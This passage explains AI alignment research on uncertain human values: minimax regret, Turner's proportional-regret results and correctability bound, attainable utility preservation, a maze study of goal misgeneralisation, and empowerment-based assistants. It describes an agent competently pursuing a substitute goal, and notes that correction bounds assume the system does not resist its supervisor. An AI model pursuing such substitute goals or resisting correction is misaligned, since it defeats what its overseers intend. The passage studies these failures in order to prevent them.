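All these people were simulated, and each task was a series of independent choices. Still, the results weaken the claim that uncertainty alone makes a system safe, because a system can be uncertain about the reward but far too sure about how a person's choices relate to it. Regret methods have the same weakness, because the online learners' bounds rely on people choosing their best option, or at least improving on the recommendation. A person who is still learning may do neither.

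### How much a worst-case limit can promise

The safety argument for minimax regret is that it limits the harm from a wrong guess about someone's values. For example, choosing B limits this harm when the agency knows nothing about w.

Turner's objection is that no such limit can be small if the system knows too little. He measures *proportional regret*, the share of the possible gain that a policy loses:

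proportional regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return).

This measure stays the same when we multiply every reward by a positive number or add a constant, so it avoids part of the scale problem that affects ordinary regret. For the official with w = 0.7, A is worth 7.6, B 7 and C 4.4, so B's proportional regret is 0.6/3.2, or about 19%.

Suppose the official might also want exactly the opposite, which would reverse the sign of every utility. C would then be the best policy, and B's proportional regret would be 2.6/3.2, or about 81%. A policy's proportional regrets under the original and reversed utilities always add up to 100%, because the best and worst policies swap places, so at least one of the two must be 50% or more. If a reward function and its reverse are both possible, and some policies are better than others, every policy therefore loses at least half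 of the possible gain in the worst case.

Turner uses this result to criticise Regan and Boutilier's method, but it applies only when the set of possible reward functions is very wide. A good compromise option can remove the problem. In the original housing example, B's worst-case proportional regret is 3/8 even before the official has answered any questions, because no two values of w rank and space the three policies in exactly opposite ways. If only A and C were available, officials with w = 0 and w = 1 would have exactly opposite preferences, and the agency could do no better than toss a coin.

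If the system knows from the start that more efficiency and more equity are both good, it can rule out many reversed utilities. If each of d weights could be positive or negative, the system needs at least d answers to rule out every pair of opposite utilities, and it may need many more to make the worst case small. The theorem is best understood as a reason not to expect caution to replace knowledge of what people want.

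Being able to correct the system later also helps. Suppose a system acts for t steps before its supervisor gives it the right policy, and it can always get back to its starting point within k steps. Turner proves that its proportional regret is then at most

1 − γ^(t + k),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, this is 14% if the correction comes after 10 steps and 65% if it comes after 100. The result holds for every possible reward function, but it assumes that the supervisor can install any policy and that the system doesn't resist. Turner calls this assumption optimistic.

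A supervisor can't correct an irreversible mistake. If people might prefer either of two outcomes and the system's first move permanently commits it to one, the supervisor may intervene too late. Turner's proposal, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the system could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In his experiments, the penalty reduced side effects even when those goals were randomly generated. A designer could add this penalty to a reward learned from people's comparisons.

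### Minimax regret across environments

A system can also pursue the wrong goal even when its training reward was correct. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse could learn to go to the corner, and would then ignore cheese anywhere else. *Goal misgeneralisation* means pursuing such a substitute goal competently in new situations.

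*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares two training objectives. The standard one maximises average return over a fixed mix of mazes. The other minimises the largest expected regret over all mazes, while an opponent looks for mazes where the policy does badly. This opponent chooses environments, whereas Regan and Boutilier's chose reward functions.

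Training for average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse in a maze learns to always go to the corner instead of pursuing the intended goal. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. The mouse's policy loses at most α on average, so if training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return, this policy is acceptable whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, with α at 1% and ε at 2%, the mouse could pass training and then fail in almost every maze it meets later.

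Under minimax regret, the same mouse would fail, because the opponent would move the cheese. The ideal policy, which can see the whole maze, has zero regret in every maze, so a policy within ε of it loses at most ε on average under any mix of mazes from the same set.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share α from 0.001% to 10%. In the first, the mouse could mistake the corner for the goal. In the second, the substitute goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, but could learn to collect far more keys than it needed.

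Standard training generalised wrongly until the share α reached about 10% in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. Training that selected mazes for high regret usually needed a much smaller share, and in the corner maze every version of it worked at 1%. The most flexible version, which could edit mazes and used the best possible return for each, did well in all three tasks at every positive share tested.

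That version had information that designers won't usually have. The more realistic one estimated the best possible return in each maze as the highest the mouse had achieved there. This method failed in the key mazes, where the version that could edit mazes did worse than standard training. When chests are rare, the mouse seldom achieves a high return by chance, so the estimate of what it is missing is too low, and the opponent focuses on the wrong mazes. If none of the available mazes separates the two goals, and editing can't create one that does, the opponent can't help.

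Maximin wouldn't be a reliable substitute for minimax regret. In a maze where the mouse can't reach the cheese, its return is low whatever it does, so an opponent that looks for low returns may choose that maze, and the mouse would learn nothing. An opponent that looks for high regret would avoid that maze, because the mouse's regret there is zero.

The results support minimax regret as a defence against one kind of failure, but they don't show that a system can do without recovering people's values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward for the intended goal is reliable in the unusual mazes, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such cases. If the reward were faulty, the opponent would train the system to pursue the faulty goal more consistently. Designers who learn a reward from comparisons would therefore need to check it in the situations the opponent finds.

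### Helping without inferring a reward

Another response to uncertain values is to help people get whatever they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. If she is equally likely to choose either of two doors leading to different rooms, her empowerment is one bit, because her choice determines which room she enters. If a box blocks one door, her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is zero. An assistant can raise it by moving the box, without knowing which room she wants to enter.

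The assistant maximises

the expected sum over time of γᵗ × I(her action at time t; a future state),

where I is the *mutual information*, or how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the future state. To estimate it, the method learns to predict future states both with and without her latest action. The difference between the two predictions becomes the assistant's reward.

The researchers prove that a person's empowerment sets a minimum on her average reward. If E is her empowerment and β measures how reliably she picks better actions, that minimum is (e/β)√E, where e is about 2.718. The result requires a long enough horizon and the ability to reach every state. It also averages over goals spread evenly across all states, so it gives little information about one person with a particular goal.

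The method was tested in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a computer model trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average reward with four assistants. Among them, reward inference first estimates the player's reward, and AvE is an earlier empowerment method.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
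| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens. But reward inference did no better than a random assistant in one kitchen and far worse in another, so it was a weak baseline. The result shows that inferring a reward can do harm in a complex task, but not that the best recovery methods would do worse than empowerment.

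*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* extends the idea to language models. It uses a language model's uncertainty to find the points where a person faces an important decision, and trains the assistant to help her reach them. The assistant can learn this without a separate reward for her goals.

Empowerment can conflict with people's goals because many goals involve giving up options. The 2024 paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which restricts where they can go on holiday. An assistant designed only to keep their options open might discourage them. The designer must also decide whose empowerment counts, since giving one person more control can leave others with less.
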